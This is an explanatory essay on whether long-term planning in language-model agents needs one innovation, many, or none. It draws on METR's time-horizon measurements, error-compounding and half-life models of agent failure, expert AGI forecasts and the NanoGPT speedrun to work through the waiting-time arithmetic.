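# Does long-term planning in language-model agents need one innovation, many, or none?

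## The question and how it arose

Long-term planning is the ability to choose actions for their effects much later, and to keep work on track until then. People do it when they write a thesis or build a house. Programs built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle short tasks much better than long ones, and AI forecasters disagree about how they could come to plan over days, months or years. Some researchers expect further use of current methods to be enough. Others think one or two large ideas are missing, and still others expect a long series of advances, many of which depend on earlier ones.

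### From language model to agent

A language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a text as input and predicts only the next token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose or a small program.

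Developers make such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and programming languages this way, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. One kind of further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a check scores them (for example, by running a program's tests), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike pretraining, which trains the model to imitate text that people have written, RL can reinforce successful solutions that nobody has written down.

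A competent programmer might take a week to replace a dental practice's paper appointment book with a website where patients book their own visits and get a text message the day before. A chatbot that receives this request can print several hundred lines of code in one go, but some of the lines will probably be wrong, and nobody has run them. The programmer instead writes a little, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the error. She asks the receptionist what happens when two patients want the same slot. On Thursday she finds that the way she stored dates on Monday sends the reminders out a day late, so she changes it.

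An agent is a language model set up to work step by step, as a programmer does. Software gives the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. The model outputs an action, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the full text. This loop continues until the model outputs that the job is finished or the software stops it. Engineers call everything around the model the scaffolding, or harness, including the loop, the tools, the files for notes and the automatic checks. Scaffolding changes the model's input and what its output can do, but not its weights. Anyone with access to a model can therefore build scaffolding, whereas changing the weights requires a training run.

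The week-long job soon runs into a limit called the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The website's code, the test results, the receptionist's answers and the record of earlier attempts may together exceed it. The scaffolding then has to drop some of the text, shorten it, or move it into a file for later. If the shortened version leaves out why the dates changed on Thursday, the agent may change them back on Friday. In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed after training, so whatever the agent has found out about this dental practice exists only in the context window and the files.

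Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can build on reasoning it has already written. For example, it can list what a reminder service needs, check the list against the receptionist's answers, and only then produce code. Early on, users got this behaviour by asking for it in the prompt. Developers later used RL to make long chains of thought far more effective. Whether that counts as a new idea or more of an old one matters a good deal to how many innovations long-term planning needs.

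### The agents of 2023

The current dispute dates from the spring of 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which wrote usable code and fluent text on almost any subject. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research told an audience at MIT that anyone who cares about solving problems and handling complex ideas has to call GPT-4 intelligent. But his team's tests had also found strange failures, which the computer scientist Cal Newport recounts. The team gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The solution is to replace the 4 with a 6, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. Asked for a sensible poem whose last line was its first line in reverse, it began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so the last line had to be gibberish. Both puzzles are easy for someone who works out the consequences of a choice before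 making it.

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, programmers were running it in loops. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were the programs that drew the most attention. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote AutoGPT, had at first wanted only a program that would email him the day's AI news. According to Fast Company, he found that existing models struggled with "tasks that require long-term planning", and he built AutoGPT to get around that. Expectations were high, and Fortune (2023) reported that BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to increase a user's Twitter following.

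The agents had a simple design. According to Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, which draws on an afternoon spent with the code of several agents, AutoGPT consisted of an initial prompt, a set of actions, a history of messages and a workspace for files and code. GPT-4 would break the goal into a to-do list, and the agent would then work through the items in a loop. The lists were often reasonable, but the agents had trouble carrying them out. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* describes agents that kept repeating the same subtask because nothing prompted them to step back, or that made up a step and got stuck on it because they had no outside feedback. An agent working on the dental practice's website might have drawn up a good plan and then got stuck on the second item.

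*AI Timelines*, a written debate between three forecasters that Oliver Habryka hosted in November 2023, gives a rough measure of how far the better agents of that year could get. Ajeya Cotra, one of the forecasters, mentioned in the debate that test agents "kind of fell over" on chores such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. In a later comment, she recalled that agents at the time were starting to manage jobs that take a person a few minutes, such as looking something up on Wikipedia, searching a file system, or writing a short program.

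People drew opposite lessons from all this. The forum post *On AutoGPT* argued that the programs were plainly unfinished, with room for tinkering at every level, and that readers were making a mistake if they failed to extrapolate from them, though it was very uncertain about where the improvement would stop. Newport concluded that no language model would ever truly plan, however large, and that developers would have to combine it with a different kind of system. An agent stuck in a loop is consistent with either view, because the cause could be clumsy scaffolding, a model never trained on long tasks, or the lack of something not yet invented.

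Newer agents have surpassed those. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt a program in 14 hours, for $251, without access to the original source code. Epoch AI and METR, the research groups that set the test, estimated that the job would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. For eight of the test's 25 programs, however, no model produced a perfect copy, and copying a program whose behaviour one can observe is a more clearly defined task than most week-long projects.

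### Three views of what is missing

The existing-methods view is that known kinds of scaffolding and training will give language models long-term planning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI when he took part in the 2023 debate, expected that a lot of training on short tasks and a little on long ones would be enough, after perhaps a few years of tinkering.

The few-breakthroughs view is that one or two large new ideas have to come first. Demis Hassabis leaned this way in a conversation with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. His candidates included better long-term planning, better memory and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after a model's release).

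According to the many-innovations view, long-term planning requires a long series of advances, many of which depend on earlier ones. Tamay Besiroglu, a former head of Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that major capabilities had been arriving about once every three years, and that several more might still be needed, including coherence over long stretches of work.

These three men were answering slightly different questions, so it is risky to compare their counts of the innovations needed. Hassabis was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with every human cognitive capability, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics. Kokotajlo and Besiroglu were talking about remote office work. Both require long-term planning, among other abilities. Hassabis could be right that AGI needs more breakthroughs, but those breakthroughs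 could concern scientific creativity, and planning could need none.

"No breakthrough" and "one innovation" are also often hard to tell apart, because people can describe a new training method as either. Suppose a laboratory finds a dependable way to score week-long projects, trains a model on thousands of them with RL, and gets an agent that delivers the dental website every time. Kokotajlo could fairly say that this was RL, a known method, after some tinkering. Someone who had expected a single breakthrough could say that the scoring method was it. Hassabis himself combines the two views, telling Kantrowitz that scaling up existing ideas, as he means it, "also involves innovation". The many-innovations view is easier to distinguish, since anyone who holds it should expect the new agent to run into further obstacles that the scoring method does not remove.

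### Why forecasters care

In November 2023, Habryka asked the three forecasters in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The question was about what AI would be able to do, and employers might take much longer to make the switch. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution, and the medians (the dates that each thought as likely to be too early as too late) were very far apart.

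| Forecaster | Affiliation in 2023 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 4 years |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation | 13 years |
| Ege Erdil | Epoch AI | 40 years |

Long-term planning is relevant to these numbers because remote jobs consist largely of projects, and a project cannot be divided cleanly into tasks, as Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues for software. An agent that can write any single page of the dental website may still fail to deliver the whole site.

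Kokotajlo and Cotra pictured similar futures, in which developers build agents out of language models and then improve them until they are good enough. Cotra expected this to take longer. She thought models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and still behaved erratically in unusual situations. Neither problem seemed insurmountable to her, but both led her to expect that developers would need larger models and more tedious work. She gave a 25% probability to Kokotajlo's scenario or something faster.

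Erdil thought there was about a 50% chance that a model of progress driven mainly by computing power, like those the other two relied on, captured most of what mattered. He said that if he had been confident in it, he would have agreed with Cotra about remote jobs. But if the model was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and his dates moved decades later. So much of the 27-year gap between his median and Cotra's comes from their different estimates of how likely the model was to be missing something important.

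Erdil found it plausible that a single thing was missing, but he did not claim to know what it was and thought any particular candidate was unlikely to be it. He expected "a boring process of engineering", in which better algorithms and bigger training runs gradually removed the defects, rather than a string of famous breakthroughs. Another participant asked why this should take thirty years after 2030, and not three, or 300. Erdil replied that he was essentially stating the betting odds he would accept on intuition. He gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175.

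## What long-term planning requires of an agent

To deliver the dental practice's website, an agent has to make a good plan, carry it out, keep track of what it has done, notice and repair its mistakes, change the plan if it turns out to be wrong, and learn from results that arrive months later. A single innovation could be enough if agents lack only one of these abilities, or lack several for the same reason. So it matters whether an agent can have one of these abilities without the others.

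### Abilities that can come apart

Making a plan and carrying it out are different abilities. The agents of 2023 could often write a reasonable to-do list, but then got stuck on one of its items. An ordinary script that backs up records every night carries out hundreds of steps without error, but it follows a plan that a person made.

Keeping track of state means knowing what is finished, what is still open and what the agent has found out so far. A database does this very well without planning anything. An agent that plans and programs well but tracks state badly may still undo a fix it made the day before. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for agents, explains that a larger context window helps only up to a point. Even with an enormous window, a model retains nothing from earlier sessions if each one starts with an empty context.

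An agent can also receive clear feedback about an error and fail to act on it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted the failed runs of two OpenAI models by what went wrong. The models were a version of GPT-4 and the newer o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it acts.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) |
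|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The samples are small, and because o1 succeeded at more tasks, its failures came from harder ones. The counts therefore can't measure how good either model was at each ability, but they suggest that one kind of failure can nearly disappear while the others remain.

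Repair brings the work back into line with the plan, whereas revision changes the plan. Suppose the receptionist mentions in passing that half the patients are over eighty and always book by telephone. The plan is then a poor one, even if every page of the website works and every test passes. An agent could be excellent at fixing bugs and never realize this. But revision depends on noticing that something is wrong and then producing a better plan, so an advance in either ability would probably improve revision too.

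Three months after the launch, the practice might report that patients miss as many appointments as before. An agent that reads this can change the reminders, but to learn from it in a fuller sense, it would have to do better on the next practice's website. Learning from late feedback is the easiest ability to separate from the rest. A simple program could remind half the patients one day ahead and the other half three days ahead, and after three months keep whichever timing worked better. It could do this without being able to write a plan, repair a fault or revise anything else.

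Separate abilities can improve together, so each doesn't necessarily need its own invention. An agent that predicted the effects of its actions more accurately would write better plans and notice sooner when a result differed from what it expected. Kwa and colleagues attribute progress up to early 2025 to improvements in reliability, adaptation to mistakes, reasoning and tool use, all of which came over the same few generations of models. Learning from late feedback is less clearly connected to the other abilities, because better prediction within one project doesn't by itself help an agent apply what it learned to the next.

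### What "long" can mean

A thesis takes many steps, many hours of work and several years, and its author learns only at the end whether it was any good. An agent's task can be very long in some of these ways and short in others, though they usually go together and are easy to treat as one quantity.

Chen and colleagues define the length of a task as the number of decisions or actions that must happen in sequence. Moving forty appointments in an on-screen calendar takes a person a few minutes, but an agent that works from screenshots may need more than a hundred actions. Other tasks can take a person a long time but require few steps. A programmer may spend a day finding a bug that can be fixed by changing one line, while a model whose training data included the same bug may spot it in a single reading.

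Calendar time is another separate measure. Registering the practice as a sender of text messages might take ten minutes of work and three weeks of waiting. The agent has no work to do during those weeks, but its session may end before they are over, and somebody may change the website.

The last meaning is the delay between a decision and any sign of whether it was right. This delay can span many moves even when little time passes. Two chess programs may finish a game in a second, and the result may still depend on a mistake made sixty moves earlier. The difficulty is working out which decision caused the result. Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as a task gets longer. After a thousand actions, one "fail" gives very little information about which action to change.

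### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task agents can manage. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define it exactly in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For a fixed population of tasks, p(t) is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task drawn from those that take a skilled person time t. The agent's 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5, and its 80% horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.8.

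To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates instead. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, scored the results automatically, and fitted a curve that is equivalent to

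p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p(t) is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Both horizons come from this one curve.

The time horizon therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes people to do. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the time horizon is not how long an agent can run on its own, as people often assume. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

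Such tasks test whether an agent can keep track of state and repair errors within one run, but not whether it can work over long stretches of calendar time or use feedback that arrives late. They are self-contained, and METR (2026) acknowledges that none involves an exchange with a person. An agent with a horizon of several weeks might still be unable to wait three weeks for the telephone company and then resume its work.

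The horizon also depends on who is timed and on the kind of work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to complete a set of repairs to METR's own software. The agents' performance was consistent with the contractors' times, so a "day-long" task in METR's sense may take an insider an hour or two. For work that requires looking at a computer screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

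### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single failure ruins the task. The probability of finishing is then p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore has even odds of finishing a task of about 69 steps, compared with about 693 steps for an agent that gets 99.9% right.

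Repairing errors can achieve the same thing as avoiding them. If an agent goes wrong in 1% of its steps but catches and undoes nine out of ten errors before they do harm, only 0.1% of its steps leave lasting damage. The effective p is 99.9%, and the even-odds length is again about 693 steps, not counting the repair steps.

Checking can also introduce errors, which this calculation leaves out. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider its answers can turn correct ones into wrong ones. If the agent's checks also made one correct step in a thousand wrong, lasting errors would roughly double, and the even-odds length would drop to about 348 steps.

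Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same arithmetic against language models in talks in 2023. He argued that each token a model produces has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

The formula follows from its assumptions, but exponential decay doesn't impose a maximum length, because halving e doubles the length a model can reach. LeCun's conclusion would also require a floor below which training cannot reduce e, and the formula doesn't imply one.

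The assumption that an agent can't recover from an error is also doubtful. A mistake in a chain of thought doesn't always carry over into the answer, and an agent can run its code and fix what fails. If every error made the job fail, an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens during a job would need to average fewer than seven errors per million tokens to have an even chance of success. Agents now complete some jobs that take people days or weeks, which is much easier to explain if they recover from most of their errors.

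But recovery usually needs some outside sign that something is wrong. Without one, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves, which Chen and colleagues count among the important negative findings in their field. Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Earlier mistakes still raised the later error rate of models that didn't write out their reasoning. Qwen3, which did write it out, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn.

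So the compounding argument is weak for programming, where a test can expose a mistake within seconds, and stronger where mistakes surface late. On the dental website, a test message would immediately show that the reminders were faulty, but a bad rule about who may book which slots could drive patients away for months before anyone realized the rule was the cause.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, however far it has already got. Its probability of completing a task that takes a human t minutes is then 2^(−t/h), where h, the agent's 50% horizon, acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent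 with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise. Ord found that his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's did, with one fewer adjustable parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

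People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they still succeeded at more than 20%. Perhaps people repair more of their errors than language-model agents do, though Ord pointed out that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

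The half-life model did much worse on a later agent, Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, the agent's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes under the model. The published figure was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The model predicts a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, while METR's curve gives 80%.

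Part of the gap may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the longer figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two figures also aren't independent, because METR reads both off the same fitted curve. Better results on long tasks can flatten that curve and lower the 80% point. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in the range of the shorter figure, which take people 2 to 30 minutes, are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a slight change in the success rate can move the 80% point by many minutes. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's March 2026 estimates were about 55 and 20 minutes, which put the 80% horizon slightly above the half-life prediction instead of below it.

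The failure rate may instead fall as a task goes on, so that an agent that has got through the beginning is more likely to get through the next hour. Ord abandoned the constant rate for this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. The curve's parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 but still too long. Ord had expected this agent to have a more human-like k and was puzzled that it didn't.

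The gap could also arise without any change in the failure rate during a task, if some tasks are much harder for agents than others of the same length. For example, an agent might always fail 16% of the tasks at every length and have a constant half-life of about six and a half hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon would be 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon 27 minutes, which are the figures METR found for Opus 4.5. Real tasks won't divide so neatly, but tasks of similar length do vary a great deal in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

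Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about an eleventh of its 50% horizon, so the curve cannot show which of these is true.

Zhao therefore turned to repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls as the work goes on, the two successes should be less likely than the one, because the agent has to get through the riskier early stage twice. Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest agents on METR's original tasks, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested that the rate rises.

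That finding rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also disappears on METR's newer set of tasks when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people completed while being timed. And as Zhao says, a rising rate doesn't necessarily mean that errors accumulate during a run, since the difficulty of tasks for an agent may grow faster than the time people need for them. Distinguishing between these two explanations would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

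Uneven difficulty seems the most likely main explanation for the 27 minutes, because METR observed it directly in repeated runs, while the evidence for a falling failure rate comes from a curve that can't establish one. If so, the agent probably fails short tasks because it lacks particular skills, and better long-term planning would do little to fix that.

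## What counts as an innovation, and how the number needed affects the wait

In 2024, developers began using RL to teach language models to write long, effective chains of thought. The blogger Scott Alexander lists this as one discovery in his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, but an engineer who worked on it might count dozens. The method requires many problems whose answers a program can check, a scoring method the model can't exploit, software that generates many long attempts efficiently, and settings that keep the training stable. Each of these consists of smaller advances. So the number of innovations that long-term planning needs depends partly on what a forecaster counts as one.

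### Ways of counting

One option is to count innovations by novelty, as METR (2026) did for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR graded each record-setting idea by depth, from shallow (such as changing a setting or upgrading a library) to breakthrough (new research that others widely adopt). It also noted whether contestants had invented, adapted or imported the idea. RL on chains of thought would probably be a breakthrough by depth but only an adaptation by origin, since people were already using both RL and chains of thought.

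Another option is to count innovations by the size of their effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though such models cost more to run. They also tested older changes themselves, and most were worth less than a factor of two. By this measure, RL on chains of thought is one large innovation.

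A forecast, however, depends on how many things must exist before long-term planning works. An idea counts only if progress would stop without it or a substitute. To work on the dental practice's website for three months, for example, an agent needs some way to retain what it learned in the first week. A much larger context window, better notes or lasting changes to its weights might each be enough, so listing all three as missing innovations would count the same need three times.

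Necessity is also the hardest of these tests to apply. Judging whether RL on chains of thought was necessary requires knowing how far agents would have got with only bigger pretraining runs and better scaffolding, and nobody ran that experiment.

A forecaster has to use the same unit for the number of innovations and for their pace. Besiroglu's figure of one every three years was for major capabilities. Someone who divides each capability into ten engineering advances will need thirty advances instead of his three capabilities, but the advances will arrive ten times as often, so the wait is still nine years. Multiplying thirty advances by three years each would wrongly give 90 years.

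### How number and order affect the wait

Suppose that an innovation takes three years on average, and that its chance of arriving in the next month doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. The wait then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that the innovation arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−t/3), which is 63% for three years.

If long-term planning needs three such innovations and researchers can pursue them all at once, the probability that all three arrive within three years is 0.63 cubed, or 25%. If work on each can start only after the one before it has arrived, the probability is

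1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/3.

The terms in the bracket cover the cases where none, one or two have arrived. For three years, x is 1 and the probability is 8%.

| What has to arrive | Average wait | Within 3 years | Within 9 years | After more than 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One innovation, averaging 3 years | 3 years | 63% | 95% | under 1% |
| Three in parallel, averaging 3 years each | 5.5 years | 25% | 86% | under 1% |
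| Three in sequence, averaging 3 years each | 9 years | 8% | 58% | 6% |
| One innovation, averaging 9 years | 9 years | 28% | 63% | 14% |
| Thirty in sequence, averaging 0.3 years each | 9 years | under 0.01% | 52% | under 0.01% |

Two forecasters can therefore agree on an average wait of nine years and still disagree about the next three. A forecaster waiting for a single large idea should give a 28% chance that the wait ends within three years, while one waiting for three ideas in sequence should give 8%. The first should also take a very long wait more seriously, because a single elusive idea may not come. If thirty small steps are needed, the quick and slow ones mostly cancel out, and the total wait has more than a 90% chance of falling between 6 and 12 years.

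The same work could be divided into three large innovations or thirty small ones, but the two divisions give different probabilities because the wait for each innovation can't be exponential in both. If a large innovation consists of ten unpredictable steps in a row, the wait for it varies much less, relative to its average, than an exponential wait. The choice of unit is therefore partly a claim about how large the unpredictable steps are. A forecaster who expects routine engineering should use many small steps, and one who thinks everything depends on a single insight should use one large step.

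The parallel case also assumes that each innovation has its own full-strength research effort. If the whole field produces one major advance every three years, three advances take nine years on average, even if none depends on another. Besiroglu's figure was for the whole field, so the numbers for sequential innovations are the appropriate ones to use with it.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes a constant pace of research, but the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. If the pace started at one innovation every three years and doubled over the next three years, the chance of getting three innovations in sequence in that time would be 18% instead of 8%. However, later innovations may be harder to find. Alexander thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, which would leave the pace roughly constant.

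Help from AI systems could shorten the wait further, though perhaps not equally for every kind of innovation. In 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun by themselves. The agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving. Such help would shorten a wait for thirty engineering advances more than a wait for one deep insight.

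The contest's official records don't settle whether agents lack deep ideas. By April 2026, four records had been credited jointly to an AI system and a person, and METR rated none of the four as deep. *Aster* (2026), which describes one of the systems, reports that three of these records sped up training by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. But METR also found that the four looked much like recent records by people alone, and four cases are too few to show a difference.

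The calculation also treats the innovations as independent. If agents lack three abilities for the same reason, one innovation could supply all three, and the chance of success within three years would be 63% again.

Nobody knows the average wait either. Suppose it is equally likely to be one year or five years per innovation, which still averages three. The chance of getting three innovations in sequence within three years then rises from 8% to 30%, and nearly all of that 30% comes from the case where the average wait is one year. The chance of waiting more than twenty years also rises, from 4% to 12%. A forecaster who is sure that several steps are missing, but unsure how hard they are, should therefore not rule out an early date.

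### The argument from Lindy's law

Alexander's essay replies to people who think AGI is far away because it requires a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that it does, and asks how long the new paradigm would take to arrive. He answers using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again.

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017, nine years before the essay. Alexander therefore expects the next discovery of that size in another nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before the essay, so he expects a discovery that large in another sixteen. He gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized discovery will come within three years, and the same chance that one the size of deep learning will come within five.

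He gives no formula, but both figures follow if the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one discovery and the next. There is then a 25% chance that at least three quarters of the gap has already passed. If nine years make up at least three quarters of it, the whole gap is at most twelve years long, and at most three years remain. In general, if a years have passed since the last discovery, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

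t / (t + a).

For a = 16, the probability reaches 25% after 5.3 years. Under this formula, the waits of nine and sixteen years are medians. The average wait is infinite because very long waits remain too likely for the average to converge.

The result depends heavily on how large the missing discovery is. Alexander's own list includes chain of thought, dated 2024. If long-term planning needs only one more discovery of that size, the formula gives a 25% chance that it will come within eight months, because two years have passed since the last one.

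It also covers only one new paradigm. Applied naively to a second, Lindy's law breaks down, because no time at all has passed when the first arrives, and the formula then predicts the next one immediately. A better extension assumes that paradigms arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the only evidence about the rate is how long ago the last one came. This reproduces Alexander's figures for one paradigm, and the chance of at least k paradigms within t years becomes

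(t / (t + a))^k.

With a = 9, the chance of getting all the needed paradigms within three years is 25% if one is needed, 6% if two are, and 2% if three are. Reaching a 25% chance takes nine years for two paradigms and about fifteen for three. The argument is therefore a good answer to someone who thinks AGI must be decades away because it needs one more breakthrough, but a weak answer to someone who thinks it needs several.

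Alexander also thinks laboratories won't risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving. If improvement stopped, he expects they would spend "a few months of confusion" trying existing proposals until one worked. If a series of paradigms were missing, by the same argument each would take months, because the proposals already exist.

He offers no evidence for so short a delay, and Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They found that the most valuable past changes saved far less computation in small models than in large ones. A laboratory might therefore have to run expensive tests of each proposal in large models to find out which one was worth having.

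### The dispute over Hofstadter's law

In the 2023 debate that Habryka hosted, Cotra and Erdil both thought that Kokotajlo's four-year forecast left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Cotra pointed out that when the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, nearly every doubt about any part of the plan is a reason to expect it to take more.

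Kokotajlo wanted to add about three years for unexpected trouble, whereas the others preferred to multiply the wait. He said that the law describes the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their plans will take, so it applies to a forecast made by imagining a series of steps, but not to one that extends a trend. For example, computer chips have improved steadily for decades, and nobody forecasts half that rate on the grounds that projects tend to run late.

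He did apply the law to his own fastest scenario. He could easily imagine the necessary systems existing by 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait to four years and got 2027. His longer scenarios were closer to extrapolated trends, so he found it very implausible that he should add fifteen years to his median.

The waiting-time arithmetic supports him on step-by-step plans. An innovation that takes three years on average has a median wait of 2.1 years. Someone who plans three of them in sequence and allows 2.1 years for each will expect to finish in 6.2 years, but the median is 8. If the three run in parallel, the planner will allow 2.1 years in total, but the median is 4.7. Both plans are too short even when the estimate for each step is unbiased. The shortfall grows in proportion to the planned time, so the right correction is to multiply that time by a factor.

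But forecasters can get a date from a trend only if they know what level it has to reach. Even if computing power keeps growing exactly as before, they can be wrong about how much of it an agent needs to manage a year-long project, or about whether computing power is enough at all, which was Erdil's main doubt. That doubt is a good reason for a wider range of dates, even if he expects the trend to continue.

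### Whether progress comes in large or small pieces

The NanoGPT speedrun is a popular example of progress by small steps. Forecasters have described its first eight months as 21 innovations that together made training 15 times faster. The list of records in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) supports the speed-up, from 45 minutes to just under 3, but 21 is not the number of innovations. The first of the 21 entries is the starting point, and the other 20 are records that together list about 38 separate changes.

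The corrected count makes the example stronger because the average change was even smaller. No record improved the time by more than a factor of 1.5. The changes also varied widely. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early ones into categories that include the network's architecture, the method for adjusting its weights and the division of work between chips.

After that, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and the contest seemed to have run out of improvements. The record then fell another 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one of the record-setters, lists 16 changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds. By March 2026, 77 records had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

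METR found that shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a factor of about 21 in this speedup, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deep ideas and breakthroughs. More novel ideas often didn't produce larger speedups. The contest's most influential invention was the Muon optimizer, a new method for adjusting a network's weights, which developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In the contest, Muon made training about 1.26 times faster, less than the 1.43-fold speedup from switching to a newly released library for one part of the network.

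Gundlach and colleagues found a very different pattern in the longer history of language models. They began with an estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they removed or replaced parts of a small model and measured how much computation it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only about 8 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 22 times, so their effects partly overlapped.

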